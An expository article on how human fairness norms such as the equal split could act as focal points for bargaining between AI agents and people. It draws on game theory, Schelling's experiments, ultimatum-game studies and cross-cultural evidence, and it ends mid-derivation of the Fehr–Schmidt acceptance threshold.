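# Fairness norms as focal points for coordination between AI agents and humans

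## Background: games with more than one reasonable outcome

A fairness norm is a shared rule about how people should divide a gain, such as splitting it equally or paying each person in proportion to their work. When two parties would both profit from a deal but could strike many different deals, a shared idea of what is fair lets each of them guess what the other will accept. The economist Thomas Schelling called an outcome a "focal point" if it stands out to each party and each expects it to stand out to the other. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) points out that AI systems acting for people will also have to bargain, first in commercial negotiations and perhaps later in strategic decisions with much higher stakes. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides the terms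 for asking whether human fairness norms could guide this bargaining.

### Dividing ten dollars

Suppose a person and a software agent can share 10 dollars. Each names a sum in whole dollars without seeing the other's. If the two sums add up to 10 or less, each receives the sum it named. If they add up to more, both get nothing. The person and the agent are the players. A strategy is a player's complete plan for the game, which here is just the sum it names, and a payoff is what the player ends up with. The agent's payoff is the money it wins for its principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

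Suppose the agent demands 6 and the person demands 4. If only the person switched to 5, the demands would total 11 and both would get nothing. If the person switched to 3 instead, they would get a dollar less. Likewise, the agent would get nothing by switching to 7 and a dollar less by switching to 5. Neither can gain by changing only its own demand. A set of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash.

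The same argument works for any exact split, including 5 and 5, 9 and 1, and even 10 and 0, where the player with nothing has no better demand to make. In whole dollars there are eleven exact splits, and all are equilibria. Both players demanding the full 10 is a twelfth equilibrium, because although both get nothing, neither can do better by changing only their own demand.

Rachmilevitch (2016), in *Punishing greediness in Divide-the-dollar games*, describes this game as a simple version of one that Nash published in 1953, and faults it because any split can be an equilibrium outcome and the slightest excess in the demands wastes the whole sum. A self-interested player therefore has every reason to demand exactly what the other player leaves, but self-interest alone gives it no reason to favor a particular split that the other player will also choose. Game theorists use the term equilibrium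 selection for whatever determines which equilibrium the players reach.

One way out is to change the rules. Rachmilevitch analyses a variant, adapted from a 1994 proposal by Brams and Taylor, in which excessive demands no longer destroy the money. The player with the lower demand gets paid first, the other player takes what remains, and players who make the same excessive demand share equally. With two players, the equal split is then the only equilibrium, because whenever both ask for the same sum above half, either can do better by asking for slightly less. But someone needs the authority to impose these rules, and two strangers trying to make a deal often have no such person.

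### Three games

The simplest game with several equilibria involves no conflict. A person wants to sit with a friend at a concert, and the friend has left the booking to a software agent. There are two concerts, Bach and Stravinsky, and the person and the agent cannot communicate. In the tables below, the person chooses the row, the agent chooses the column, and the person's payoff comes first.

| Pure coordination | Agent: Bach | Agent: Stravinsky |
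|---|---|---|
| Person: Bach | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Person: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both ways of matching are equilibria, and neither side minds which one comes about. All they have to do is guess alike.

In another version of the game, the person prefers Bach and the friend prefers Stravinsky, but each would still rather go together than hear their preferred concert alone. This version is called both Battle of the Sexes and Bach or Stravinsky.

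| Bach or Stravinsky | Agent: Bach | Agent: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Person: Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Person: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Again both matches are equilibria, and both are efficient (economists say Pareto-optimal), meaning no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. But the players now rank them in opposite orders. Stastny and colleagues define a bargaining problem this way, as a game with several efficient equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. The ten-dollar game is one, and so is a dropped phone call, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). Each caller would like the other to pay for calling back, but if both wait they never talk, and if both dial they get a busy signal.

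In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers a division of the 10 dollars, and the other, the responder, then accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The responder's strategy can be expressed as an acceptance threshold, the smallest offer the responder will accept. Two offers and two thresholds are enough to show the structure. Here the proposer chooses the row, and the proposer's payoff comes first.

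| Ultimatum game | Responder accepts 1 or more | Responder accepts only 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer offers 1 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Proposer offers 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

The traditional analysis works backwards from the last move. A responder who cares only about money and is offered 1 dollar takes it, because the alternative is nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers 1 dollar and keeps 9. This is the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is still the best available at every point where that player might have to act.

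The lower right cell is still a Nash equilibrium. If the responder will reject anything under 5, the proposer's best offer is 5. And if the offer is 5, the responder loses nothing by planning to reject lower offers, because none is made. The same reasoning makes any other split an equilibrium. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) studies a version with 40 units to divide and a smallest offer of 1. It counts 40 equilibria in which the offer exactly meets the responder's threshold, and only the one with the minimal offer survives backward reasoning.

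They also doubted that backward reasoning is a good guide to what players do, and the doubt has some force, since people in laboratories commonly offer half. In their view, players reach an outcome by trial and error. A responder who would refuse low offers loses money by doing so only when low offers come in. Once most proposers have stopped making them, responders have very little reason to lower the minimum they will accept. Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006), in *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, conclude that any efficient division is an equilibrium that a social norm might make focal. On that reading, the ultimatum game has the same difficulty as the ten-dollar game, despite its tidy textbook solution.

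### The cost of having no selection rule

In Bach or Stravinsky, we can calculate exactly how much players lose if nothing selects an equilibrium for them. With no shared history and no way to talk, neither player has grounds for expecting the other to give way. The game has a third equilibrium, called a mixed equilibrium, that treats the two players alike. Each chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between the two concerts.

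Let q be the probability that the agent books Bach. The person then expects a payoff of 3q from Bach and 2(1 − q) from Stravinsky. These are equal when 3q = 2 − 2q, so q = 0.4. The same calculation from the agent's side shows that the person goes to Bach with probability 0.6, so each player chooses its own favourite 60% of the time.

They both go to Bach with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and both to Stravinsky with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so they meet 48% of the time. In another 36% of cases each goes to its own favourite, and in the remaining 16% each goes to the other's favourite, so they don't meet. The expected payoff is 0.24 × 3 + 0.24 × 2 = 1.2 for each player. A player who always goes to the concert it likes less gets 2, provided the other always goes there too, so even the player a fixed rule disfavours does better with the rule than without one.

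The players do better still if both can see the same fair coin and both take heads to mean Bach and tails to mean Stravinsky. They always meet, and each expects an average payoff of (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. Nobody has to enforce this, because once the coin shows heads and the agent expects the person at Bach, the agent gets 2 by booking Bach and 0 by booking Stravinsky. The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the general idea in 1974 under the name correlated equilibrium, in which the players tie their choices to a common signal and neither gains by ignoring it as long as the other follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, where each player expects 2/3 from randomising separately and 1.5 from the shared coin.

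The coin does not change any payoff in the table. It works because both players see it, attach the same meaning to it and expect each other to act on it. Traffic lights work the same way. The coin's fairness is also hard to dispute in this game, since the two players' positions mirror each other and the total is 5 wherever they meet. Stastny and colleagues note that every impartial way of ranking outcomes recommends the coin here, though these rankings can disagree once the positions are unequal.

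### Conventions and social norms

People mostly manage without coins, because they have conventions. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in five clauses. A regularity in how members of a population behave in some recurring situation is a convention when:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
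3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers general conformity, given that all the others, or all but one, conform;
5. there is an alternative regularity, incompatible with this one, that everyone would likewise prefer to see followed by all if all, or all but one, were following it.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right fits every clause. The fifth clause makes a convention arbitrary in Lewis's sense, since driving on the left would have worked as well. The third clause fits bargaining less well. The concert-goers agree that meeting is better than not meeting, but they disagree about where, so their preferences are only partly the same.

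The philosopher Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines conventions and social norms by what people believe about each other. Someone who follows a convention believes that enough others conform (an empirical expectation) and prefers to conform provided that they do (a conditional preference). Someone who follows a social norm also believes that enough others think one ought to conform and may punish those who don't (a normative expectation). This belief about other people's beliefs can be wrong, so a norm can persist even when most of its followers privately dislike it, if each of them believes the others sincerely support it.

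Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game knows that a particular responder will accept 1 dollar. If equal offers were only a convention in Bicchieri's sense, a way of getting the deal through, the proposer would have no reason to offer 5 dollars. A proposer who follows a norm of equal division may offer 5 anyway, because other people do and think one should.

The distinction between a convention and a norm can be unclear in games with more than one reasonable outcome. Bicchieri considers two parties who must use the same signalling code, with payoffs of 2 and 1 depending on whose favourite code they adopt. Once they have settled on a code, the party who gave way has two grievances if the other deviates, because it made a sacrifice and then lost the benefit. The parties might well agree on a penalty for deviating. For Bicchieri, whether they then have a norm or still a convention depends on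 whether they comply to avoid the penalty or because they want to communicate.

Researchers disagree about what norms do to a game. In an earlier chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri argues that social norms transform mixed-motive games, including the ultimatum game, into coordination games, because people who expect others to follow the norm come to prefer following it themselves. Binmore and Swierzbinski hold that norms evolved to select among equilibria that already exist in the repeated games of everyday life. The ultimatum game fits their view, because the equal offer is already an equilibrium when players care only about money. Their view explains less about a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where betraying the other player earns more whatever the other does, so cooperation can be stable only if the players want something besides the money.

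The difference affects what an artificial agent needs in order to follow a norm. If the norm only selects an equilibrium, an agent that pursues only money can follow it, given correct expectations about people. If the norm works by changing what people want, the agent needs some reason to comply even when compliance costs money. In both cases, the agent must first recognise that the rule applies to its situation, which is a condition in Bicchieri's definition of a social norm.

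### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given everything the agent has observed so far. After each stretch of play, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The goal is usually to maximise the expected discounted sum of future rewards, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. An agent whose partner always books Bach, for example, will learn to book Bach. Fairness affects what the agent learns only if the designer includes it in the reward or the training partners already act fairly.

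The choice of test partners therefore matters. Self-play measures how well an agent does with the partners it had in training, and cross-play measures how well it does with partners from separate training. Suppose many laboratories each train a pair of agents on Bach or Stravinsky, and half of the pairs settle on each concert. In self-play every pair meets, and the average payoff is 2.5, the same as with the coin. If the agents are instead matched at random across laboratories, they meet only half the time, because their conventions often differ. Their average payoff falls to 1.25, barely more than the 1.2 that players get by randomising separately.

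Stastny and colleagues worry particularly about cases where principals train their systems separately and offline, then deploy them to deal with one another. A person who meets such an agent is also a cross-play partner, with habits of dividing things that come from human society and not from the agent's training. The person and the agent will rarely have a coin that both can see and have agreed to obey, but they may have a norm such as the equal split, which the person already knows and an agent might learn. The question is whether a human fairness norm can coordinate people and AI agents as the coin would, so that each side knows what to ask for and can count on the other to ask for the rest.

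## How focal points select an outcome

Thomas Schelling asked a group of students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A bar or a library would have worked just as well, and any place and time is an equilibrium if both people choose it. The station stood out only because people were already used to meeting there.

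### From a prominent feature to a best reply

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) explains how such a feature can select an outcome. When something makes one outcome stand out and both players notice it, each expects the other to act on it, because each knows that the other is also looking for something they can both use. Going to Grand Central is then the best reply, just as booking Bach is the best reply to someone who will be at Bach. The feature needs no merit of its own. If a sign in a department store tells separated customers to meet at the information booth, a couple who have lost each other will go there even if the booth is far from both.

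The same steps can select an outcome when players' interests conflict. Schelling asked people to choose heads or tails, with the payoffs of Bach or Stravinsky. Matching on heads paid A 3 dollars and B 2, and matching on tails paid A 2 and B 3. B does better by choosing heads only if A is more than 60% likely to choose it. In Schelling's informal sample, 16 of the 22 people in A's position (73%) chose heads, so choosing heads was worth about 1.45 dollars to B on average, and choosing tails about 0.82. Of the 22 people in B's position, 15 chose heads. Pairs drawn at random from the two groups would match 58% of the time, compared with 48% in the mixed equilibrium.

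Schelling's two army commanders face the problem with more at stake. Each wants as much territory as possible without a battle, and must order troops to hold a line without knowing which line the other has chosen. They will fight if their lines overlap, and Schelling assumes they will also fight if there is a gap between the lines. A river crossed his map, and more than 60% of the people on each side drew their line exactly along it. A road would have been an equally natural boundary, but the map had several roads and no indication of which one to use. Of the 56 possible pairs among people who avoided the river, 55 failed to match.

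The river may well leave one commander with the poorer land, but that commander does best to accept it, because no other line offers much chance of avoiding a battle. Even ignorance can be an advantage. In a variant of another of Schelling's problems, two parachutists had to meet, but only one knew where the other had landed. Most people in the uninformed role stayed where they were, and nearly all those in the informed role walked the whole way.

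Rivers and the word "heads" are label-based cues, meaning names, positions and other details that don't affect the payoffs. A payoff-based cue is a feature of the payoffs, such as equality or the largest total. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, explain that most experiments have used labels because they make it easier to distinguish coordination from preference. Someone who picks an equal outcome may simply like equality, but hardly anyone prefers the letter X for its own sake. If people choose X more often when they need to match, they are probably using it to coordinate.

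### Level-k reasoning and team reasoning

Schelling's account does not explain why each player expects the other to act on the prominent feature. Best-reply reasoning alone cannot produce that expectation, because both players choosing tails is also an equilibrium.

In level-k theory, level-0 players don't think about their partner and choose either at random or whatever catches their eye. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 partner, a level-2 player the best reply to a level-1 partner, and so on. If "heads" catches the eye of level-0 players, everyone above them will choose heads too. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory, each player chooses the best reply to a mixture of all the lower levels.

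Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory of team reasoning, in which each player looks for the combination of choices that would be best for the pair and then does their part in it, rather than deciding what to do based on the other's likely choice. Two people who both follow the rule "go to the most obvious meeting place" will do better than two people with no rule, so each follows it.

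The two theories often lead to the same choice, so Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested them with games in which they lead to different choices. In a typical game, two players each choose one of five options and earn nothing unless they choose the same one. Matching on any of four options pays each player 10, and matching on the fifth pays each player 9. The labels don't easily distinguish the four 10s. A level-1 player who expects a random choice from the partner values each 10 at 10 × 1/5 = 2 and the 9 at 1.8, and so picks a 10. Higher levels do the same. But two players who each pick a 10 at random match only one time in four and average 2.5, whereas two players who both pick the 9 are sure of 9. Team reasoning therefore leads to the 9.

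Large majorities chose the 9 in Amsterdam, but players in Nottingham spread almost evenly over all the options, which neither theory predicts. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that, as a whole, one experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. They suspected that other games in the session explained the difference. The Amsterdam players had also faced games whose labels included an odd one out, which may have taught them to look for the option unlike the rest. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, later designed games to separate team reasoning from a best reply to random play, and the results went against the best reply to random play.

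*Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) gives another reason to doubt that level-k theory explains every focal point. Players can often match on a label with unpleasant associations if it is the only one of its kind, even though few would be expected to pick it for its own sake. They seem to be looking for a label that will work for both of them.

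Neither team reasoning nor level-k theory did well across the 18 games that Faillo and colleagues gave to 126 students in Trento. Each game showed three circles, and two players earned money only if they chose the same one. In one game, the first circle paid 10 euros to one player and 9 to the other, the second reversed those payments, and the third paid 9 and 8. The players had no good way to agree on one of the first two circles. If both chose between those two at random, they would match half the time and average 4.75 euros each. Team reasoning therefore recommends the third circle, but only 5.6% of players chose it. When Faillo and colleagues raised the 8 to 9, so that the third circle paid both players equally, 69% chose it. Level-k theory predicts that players above level 0 will avoid the third circle in both games.

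Most of the students behaved as level-k theory predicts in some games and as team reasoning predicts in others. Faillo and colleagues conclude that people use both kinds of reasoning and that the details of the game influence which one they use. *Bargaining over communal endowments after prior interaction* reports that people who have already interacted are more likely to use team reasoning when they bargain, so the players' history may matter too.

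### How conflict weakens labels

Measuring how well a label works requires more than counting the people who follow it. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, who compare language models with people, use a measure from Bardsley and colleagues called the coordination index. If n people choose among several options and m_j of them choose option j, the index is

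CI = Σ_j m_j(m_j − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

The top of the fraction counts the ordered pairs of people who chose the same option, and the bottom counts all ordered pairs. The index is therefore the probability that two people drawn at random matched. Suppose 76 people out of 100 choose X and 24 choose Y. Then 76 × 75 + 24 × 23 = 6,252 of the 9,900 pairs match, or 63%. In a very large group the figure approaches 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64%. If everyone in that group flipped a coin between the two options, about 50% of pairs would match, so a label that 76% of people follow adds only about 14 percentage points.

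Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found this 76–24 division when matching on either X or Y paid each player $5. They then made one player's payoff larger at X and the other's larger at Y. The table shows the results that Isoni, Sugden and Zheng report, next to the mixed equilibrium's matching rate.

| Payoffs when the players match | Players choosing X | Expected matching rate | Mixed equilibrium |
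|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% | 50% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% | 50% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% | 50% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% | 44% |

A difference of ten cents was enough to remove the label's advantage. Two people drawn from a single group that divides 52–48 would match about half the time, so the rate could fall to 38% only if players in the two roles behaved differently. The figures imply that when the difference was ten cents, roughly three quarters of the players in each role chose the option that paid the other player more. With 6 or 10 dollars on offer, most players in both roles chose the option that paid themselves more. Either pattern makes the two players likely to choose different options.

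Level-k theory can explain this result if level-0 players choose the larger payoff and use the label only to break a tie. When the payoffs are equal, players therefore follow the label. When they are unequal, a level-0 player insists on the larger payoff, a level-1 player expects that and gives way, and a level-2 player expects the partner to give way and so insists. Two players at the same level either both insist or both give way, so they fail to match. Team reasoning explains the result less well, because people who can use X to match at 5 dollars each should also be able to use it when their payoffs differ by ten cents.

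Labels help players coordinate better when the game looks like bargaining. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, placed discs with money values on a nine-by-nine grid that also held a base for each player. The players claimed discs without seeing each other's claims. They kept what they claimed unless both claimed the same disc, in which case both got nothing. In some two-disc games, one disc lay near each base, which suggested that each player should take the nearer one. In others, the discs' positions did not suggest who should take which. The table gives the players' expected earnings as a percentage of the money on the grid.

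| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | No hint from position |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Nearness produced a statistically significant improvement with payoffs of 6 and 5 and of 8 and 3, but not with payoffs of 10 and 1, where the conflict between the players was greatest. So Crawford's result does not apply to every label when payoffs differ. This may be because nearness links each disc to a player, much as everyday ideas of possession do, while the letter X is linked to neither.

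When payoffs are unequal, one player ends up with less than the other, and the players also disagree about where to match. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated these two difficulties with the pizza night game. A couple must meet for dinner without communicating. In the usual version, the wife prefers pizza and the husband prefers curry. On pizza night they choose between two pizza restaurants, so she will enjoy the meal more than he does wherever they meet, but neither has a reason to prefer one restaurant. Players coordinated more often in this game than in the usual one, even when one player stood to earn 17 and the other only 4, but less often than in pure coordination games. Inequality therefore makes coordination somewhat harder, but disagreement about where to meet has a larger effect.

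Hiding the conflict of interest does not remove the problem. In one experiment that Isoni, Sugden and Zheng describe, players who knew only their own disc values claimed the nearer disc less often than players who knew that their interests conflicted. Letting two people decide together as one player helped somewhat, especially when payoff differences were small.

### Labels attached to players

Some cues single out a player instead of an option. Cooper and colleagues (1993), whose experiments Isoni, Sugden and Zheng review, used a Bach or Stravinsky game in which each player's favourite outcome paid that player 600 points and the other 200. In the plain game, pairs reached the row player's favourite outcome 19% of the time. This rose to 63% when the row player could leave the game with 100 points for each player, which is less than either would get by matching. It was 62% when the row player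 moved first, although the column player never learned what the row player had done, and 96% when the row player could send a non-binding message.

In standard theory, a useless exit option and an unseen first move should make no difference. They may have worked because they drew both players' attention to the row player, which settled who should get the larger payoff. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng suggest that player labels may work better when players' interests conflict because they identify the favoured person directly.

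A focal point can favour someone who has done nothing to deserve the advantage. Holm (2000) told players in Sweden whether their partner was a man or a woman, and both men and women insisted on their own favourite outcome more often when their partner was a woman. This improved coordination in mixed pairs, at the woman's expense, but worsened it in pairs of women, because both were more likely to insist. An American sample showed the effect only among women. Since the labels "man" and "woman" described real people, it is unclear whether the players were using gender to coordinate or acting on their attitudes towards women.

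### Equality as a cue

An equal outcome, where one is available, avoids the question of who should get the larger share. This gives it an advantage over the letter X, which works only if one player accepts the smaller payoff. When Schelling asked people to claim part of 100 dollars without communicating, 36 of 40 claimed exactly 50.

However, other information can displace the equal split. Schelling also asked two people with yearly incomes of 100 and 150 dollars to share a tax of 25 dollars. If their offers fell short of the total, each would have to pay the full 25. The problem has the same structure as dividing 100 dollars, but most people in both positions split the tax 10 and 15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people went back to an equal division, because no single adjustment for all those details was obvious enough to try.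 Schelling therefore regarded even the 50–50 split as arbitrary, and as fair only when the players know nothing that might justify another division, such as where the money came from or who needs it more.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1992) tested the equal split against a rival cue, the number of aces each player held. They dealt each player four cards from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth 10 pounds, so unless one player held all of them, the players had to pool their cards and each demand a share. If the demands came to more than 10 pounds, there was no agreement. Among players with two aces, 95% demanded 5 pounds. When one player held three aces and the other held one, dividing the money in proportion to aces would have given them 7.50 and 2.50. Of the players with three aces, 52% demanded 5 pounds, 24% demanded 6 pounds and only 12% demanded 7.50. Of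 those with one ace, 48% demanded 5 pounds and 33% demanded 2.50.

On these figures, a player with three aces would have earned the most by demanding 5 pounds. That demand could succeed with at least 81% of the one-ace players, for an average of at least 4.05. A demand for 7.50 could succeed with at most 52% of them, for an average of no more than 3.90. A demand for 6 did worse still, because it was too high for every partner who claimed half. So even the players whom the cards favoured did better by ignoring them. The aces did affect what people asked for, but the resulting uncertainty caused some pairs to fail to agree, whereas two-ace players almost always succeeded.

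People will also give up money to match on an equal outcome. In another of Crawford's experiments, described by Faillo and colleagues, players chose among three slices of a pie, one of which was a different colour. The odd slice paid 5 dollars to each player, while each of the other two paid 10 to one player and 5 to the other. Matching on either of those would have left nobody worse off, but 83% chose the equal slice. In a version with 6 in place of 10, 90% did. When the odd slice in that version paid 7 and 5 instead of 5 and 5, only 29% chose it, even though the change left neither player worse off.

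Equality seems to help players coordinate only when it singles out one option, as the river did. When Faillo and colleagues offered three equal splits, two paying 10 to each player and one paying 9 to each, only 13.5% chose the 9. When two circles paid 10 to one player and 9 to the other, each favouring a different player, 43.7% chose a third that paid 8 to each, even though both players would have earned more by matching on either of the others. Being the least unequal outcome can also be enough, as 69% chose a circle paying 11 and 10 when the alternatives paid 12 and 9.

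Payoffs also take priority over labels when people can bargain openly. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng describe a version of the disc game in which players could see each other's claims and had 90 seconds to adjust their own. Players rarely left money unclaimed, and they tended to choose the least unequal of the divisions that used all of it. Nearness mainly influenced who received the larger share when some inequality was unavoidable. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) found signs that equality and nearness also both influenced 100 people who played 24 games without communicating. Depending on the game, between 35% and 63% of players claimed every disc. Most of the others claimed a share from the least unequal division that left nothing over. Players also preferred near discs to far ones, although some did not take the advantage that the discs'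 positions gave them.

They may have declined it because they expected their partner to resist, or because they disliked being ahead. Most evidence about equality is ambiguous in the same way. In one game that Isoni, Sugden and Zheng report, players could match on 7 and 6 or on 6 and 6, and 40% chose the equal outcome. Neither player earned more from it than from the unequal one, so those who chose it may have thought it the more obvious outcome to coordinate on or simply preferred equal payoffs. Removing the equality would change the payoffs, whereas an experimenter can replace a label such as X with another letter without changing what the players earn. The equal offers common in ultimatum games are ambiguous too, since guilt, reciprocity or a social norm could also produce them.

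Faillo and colleagues' results partly separate a dislike of inequality from an attempt to coordinate. In their experiment, 69% of players chose the circle paying 9 to each player over circles paying 10 to one and 9 to the other. If these players were level-1 reasoners who disliked inequality, they would have had to give up a euro merely to avoid being ahead of their partner. Faillo and colleagues find that implausible, and it is more likely that the players were trying to match each other's choices. Even so, a liking for equality may have made it easier for them to think as a team.

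A player who demands half only because it is focal would demand more if they learned that the other player was willing to accept less than half, while a player who cares enough about equality would still ask for half.

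## Fairness norms in bargaining experiments

The ultimatum game helps distinguish these two kinds of player because the responder sees the offer and doesn't have to guess what the proposer will do. People often reject an offer of 2 dollars out of 10, which loses them 2 dollars and doesn't help them coordinate with anyone. They may dislike ending up with less than the proposer, they may be upholding a norm that they expect others to follow, or they may be repeating a habit that worked well in earlier bargaining.

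### Offers and rejections

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment with the ultimatum game, in which players divided 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the most common offer was exactly half, made by 7 of the 21 proposers, and the average was 37%. A week later, when the players had experience of the game, only 2 of the 21 offers were equal splits and the average fell to 32%. Responders rejected 5 of them.

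Later experiments found slightly higher offers. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) is a meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40% of the money and responders rejected 16% of offers. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that the equal split is the most common offer and describes this finding as extremely robust. Responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50%, but the acceptance rate quickly approaches zero once offers fall below 20%.

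These rejections make generous offers profitable. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, a majority of responders reject offers of 20% or less. A proposer who offers 2 dollars out of 10 therefore keeps the other 8 dollars in fewer than half of cases, and earns under 4 dollars on average. A proposer who offers 5 dollars keeps the other 5 almost every time. Güth and Kocher report that the most profitable offer is either half or around 40%, so even a proposer who cares only about money has good reason to offer a large share.

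The dictator game removes this reason, because the recipient has to take whatever the proposer gives. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, cite an earlier meta-analysis in which dictators gave away 28% on average and 36% of them gave nothing. The gap between this 28% and the usual ultimatum offer of 40% suggests that fear of rejection accounts for part of that offer. It can't account for all of it, since most dictators still give something.

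Rejection rates also depend on how experimenters measure the acceptance threshold. Some ask responders to state in advance the smallest offer they will accept, while others show them an actual offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found rejection rates about 13 percentage points higher with the first method, possibly because refusing a hypothetical 2 dollars is easier than refusing an actual offer of 2 dollars.

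### Larger sums

Half of the results that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled came from games over 10 dollars or less, which leaves open whether people would still insist on fairness if it cost them more. Larney and colleagues combined 31 studies, with 3,233 participants, that varied the stakes in the ultimatum and dictator games. Larger stakes reduced the share of the money offered by 0.02 standard deviations in the ultimatum game, which is practically nothing, and by 0.14 standard deviations in the dictator game, which is still a small effect.

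Responders are more sensitive to the stakes. This is hard to measure, partly because proposers seldom make low offers. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in northeast India whose design produced many low offers. Larney and colleagues put the stakes at between 41 cents and 410 dollars. Responders rejected the same percentage offer less often as the sum grew, and they rejected almost no offers at the highest stakes. Proposers also offered smaller shares when more money was at stake.

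Rejecting a 20% offer costs a responder 8 cents in the smallest of these games and 82 dollars in the largest. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, point out that as the sum grows, a rejection would cost the proposer more, which is a reason to offer a larger share, but it would also cost the responder more, which makes a smaller share safer. These opposing pressures may cancel out over a wide range of sums. Karagözoğlu and Urhan consider the evidence mixed overall, and suggest that behaviour may approach the selfish prediction only when the stakes are very large.

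### Differences between societies

Most of the early evidence came from university students, but typical offers vary much more outside universities. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich et al., 2001) reports results from the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% of the stake among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the Lamalera, who hunt whales in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people relied more on market exchange.

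Rejections also varied. Machiguenga responders accepted almost every offer, even very low ones, so their average offer of 26% may reflect the lack of a norm for sharing windfalls with strangers rather than a norm of dividing them unequally. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders rejected offers of more than half. Henrich and colleagues connected these rejections to local customs of gift-giving, in which accepting a large gift creates a duty to repay it.

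Differences between modern countries are harder to attribute to culture. Oosterbeek and colleagues describe one study in which Americans offered more than the Japanese and another in which they offered less. Each study sampled only one place in each country, so the results may reflect differences between cities or universities. In the pooled data, offers did not differ significantly between regions of the world, although Asian responders rejected offers more often than American responders did. Of the cultural traits tested, only respect for authority was related to offers, which were lower where people respected authority more.

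Jackson and Xing's *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games* (2014) tested whether cultural differences affect coordination. Players in India and the United States chose Purple, Orange or Green and earned money only if they matched. Purple paid one player much more than the other, Orange reversed the payoffs, and Green paid both players the same, for a slightly smaller total. Isoni and colleagues report that Green was the most common choice when nothing drew attention to any colour. When the experimenters drew attention to one of the unequal outcomes, Indian players were more likely than Americans to follow the hint. Americans responded more strongly when the hint pointed to Green.

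Jackson and Xing found that players predicted their partner's choice more accurately, matched more often and earned more when the partner came from their own country. Any pair could have coordinated on either the equal outcome or an agreed unequal one. Mixed pairs did worse because the players had different expectations about which of these the other would choose.

### A dislike of being behind

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, gave the best-known mathematical form to the idea that people dislike unequal payoffs. Player i, who receives x_i while the other player receives x_j, has the utility

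U_i = x_i − a · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − b · max(x_i − x_j, 0).

Utility is a number that is higher for outcomes the player prefers. The weight a measures how much the player minds being behind, and b measures how much the player minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that 0 ≤ b < 1 and b ≤ a, so people mind being ahead no more than being behind.

This formula implies an acceptance threshold. Let the total be 1 and let the proposer offer a share s of less than half. The responder would receive s and the proposer 1 − s, which puts the responder behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting gives the responder a utility of s − a(1 − 2s). Rejecting gives 0, because both players get nothing and are therefore equal. The responder accepts if

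s − a(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, or s(1 + 2a) ≥ a, or s ≥ a/(1 + 2a).

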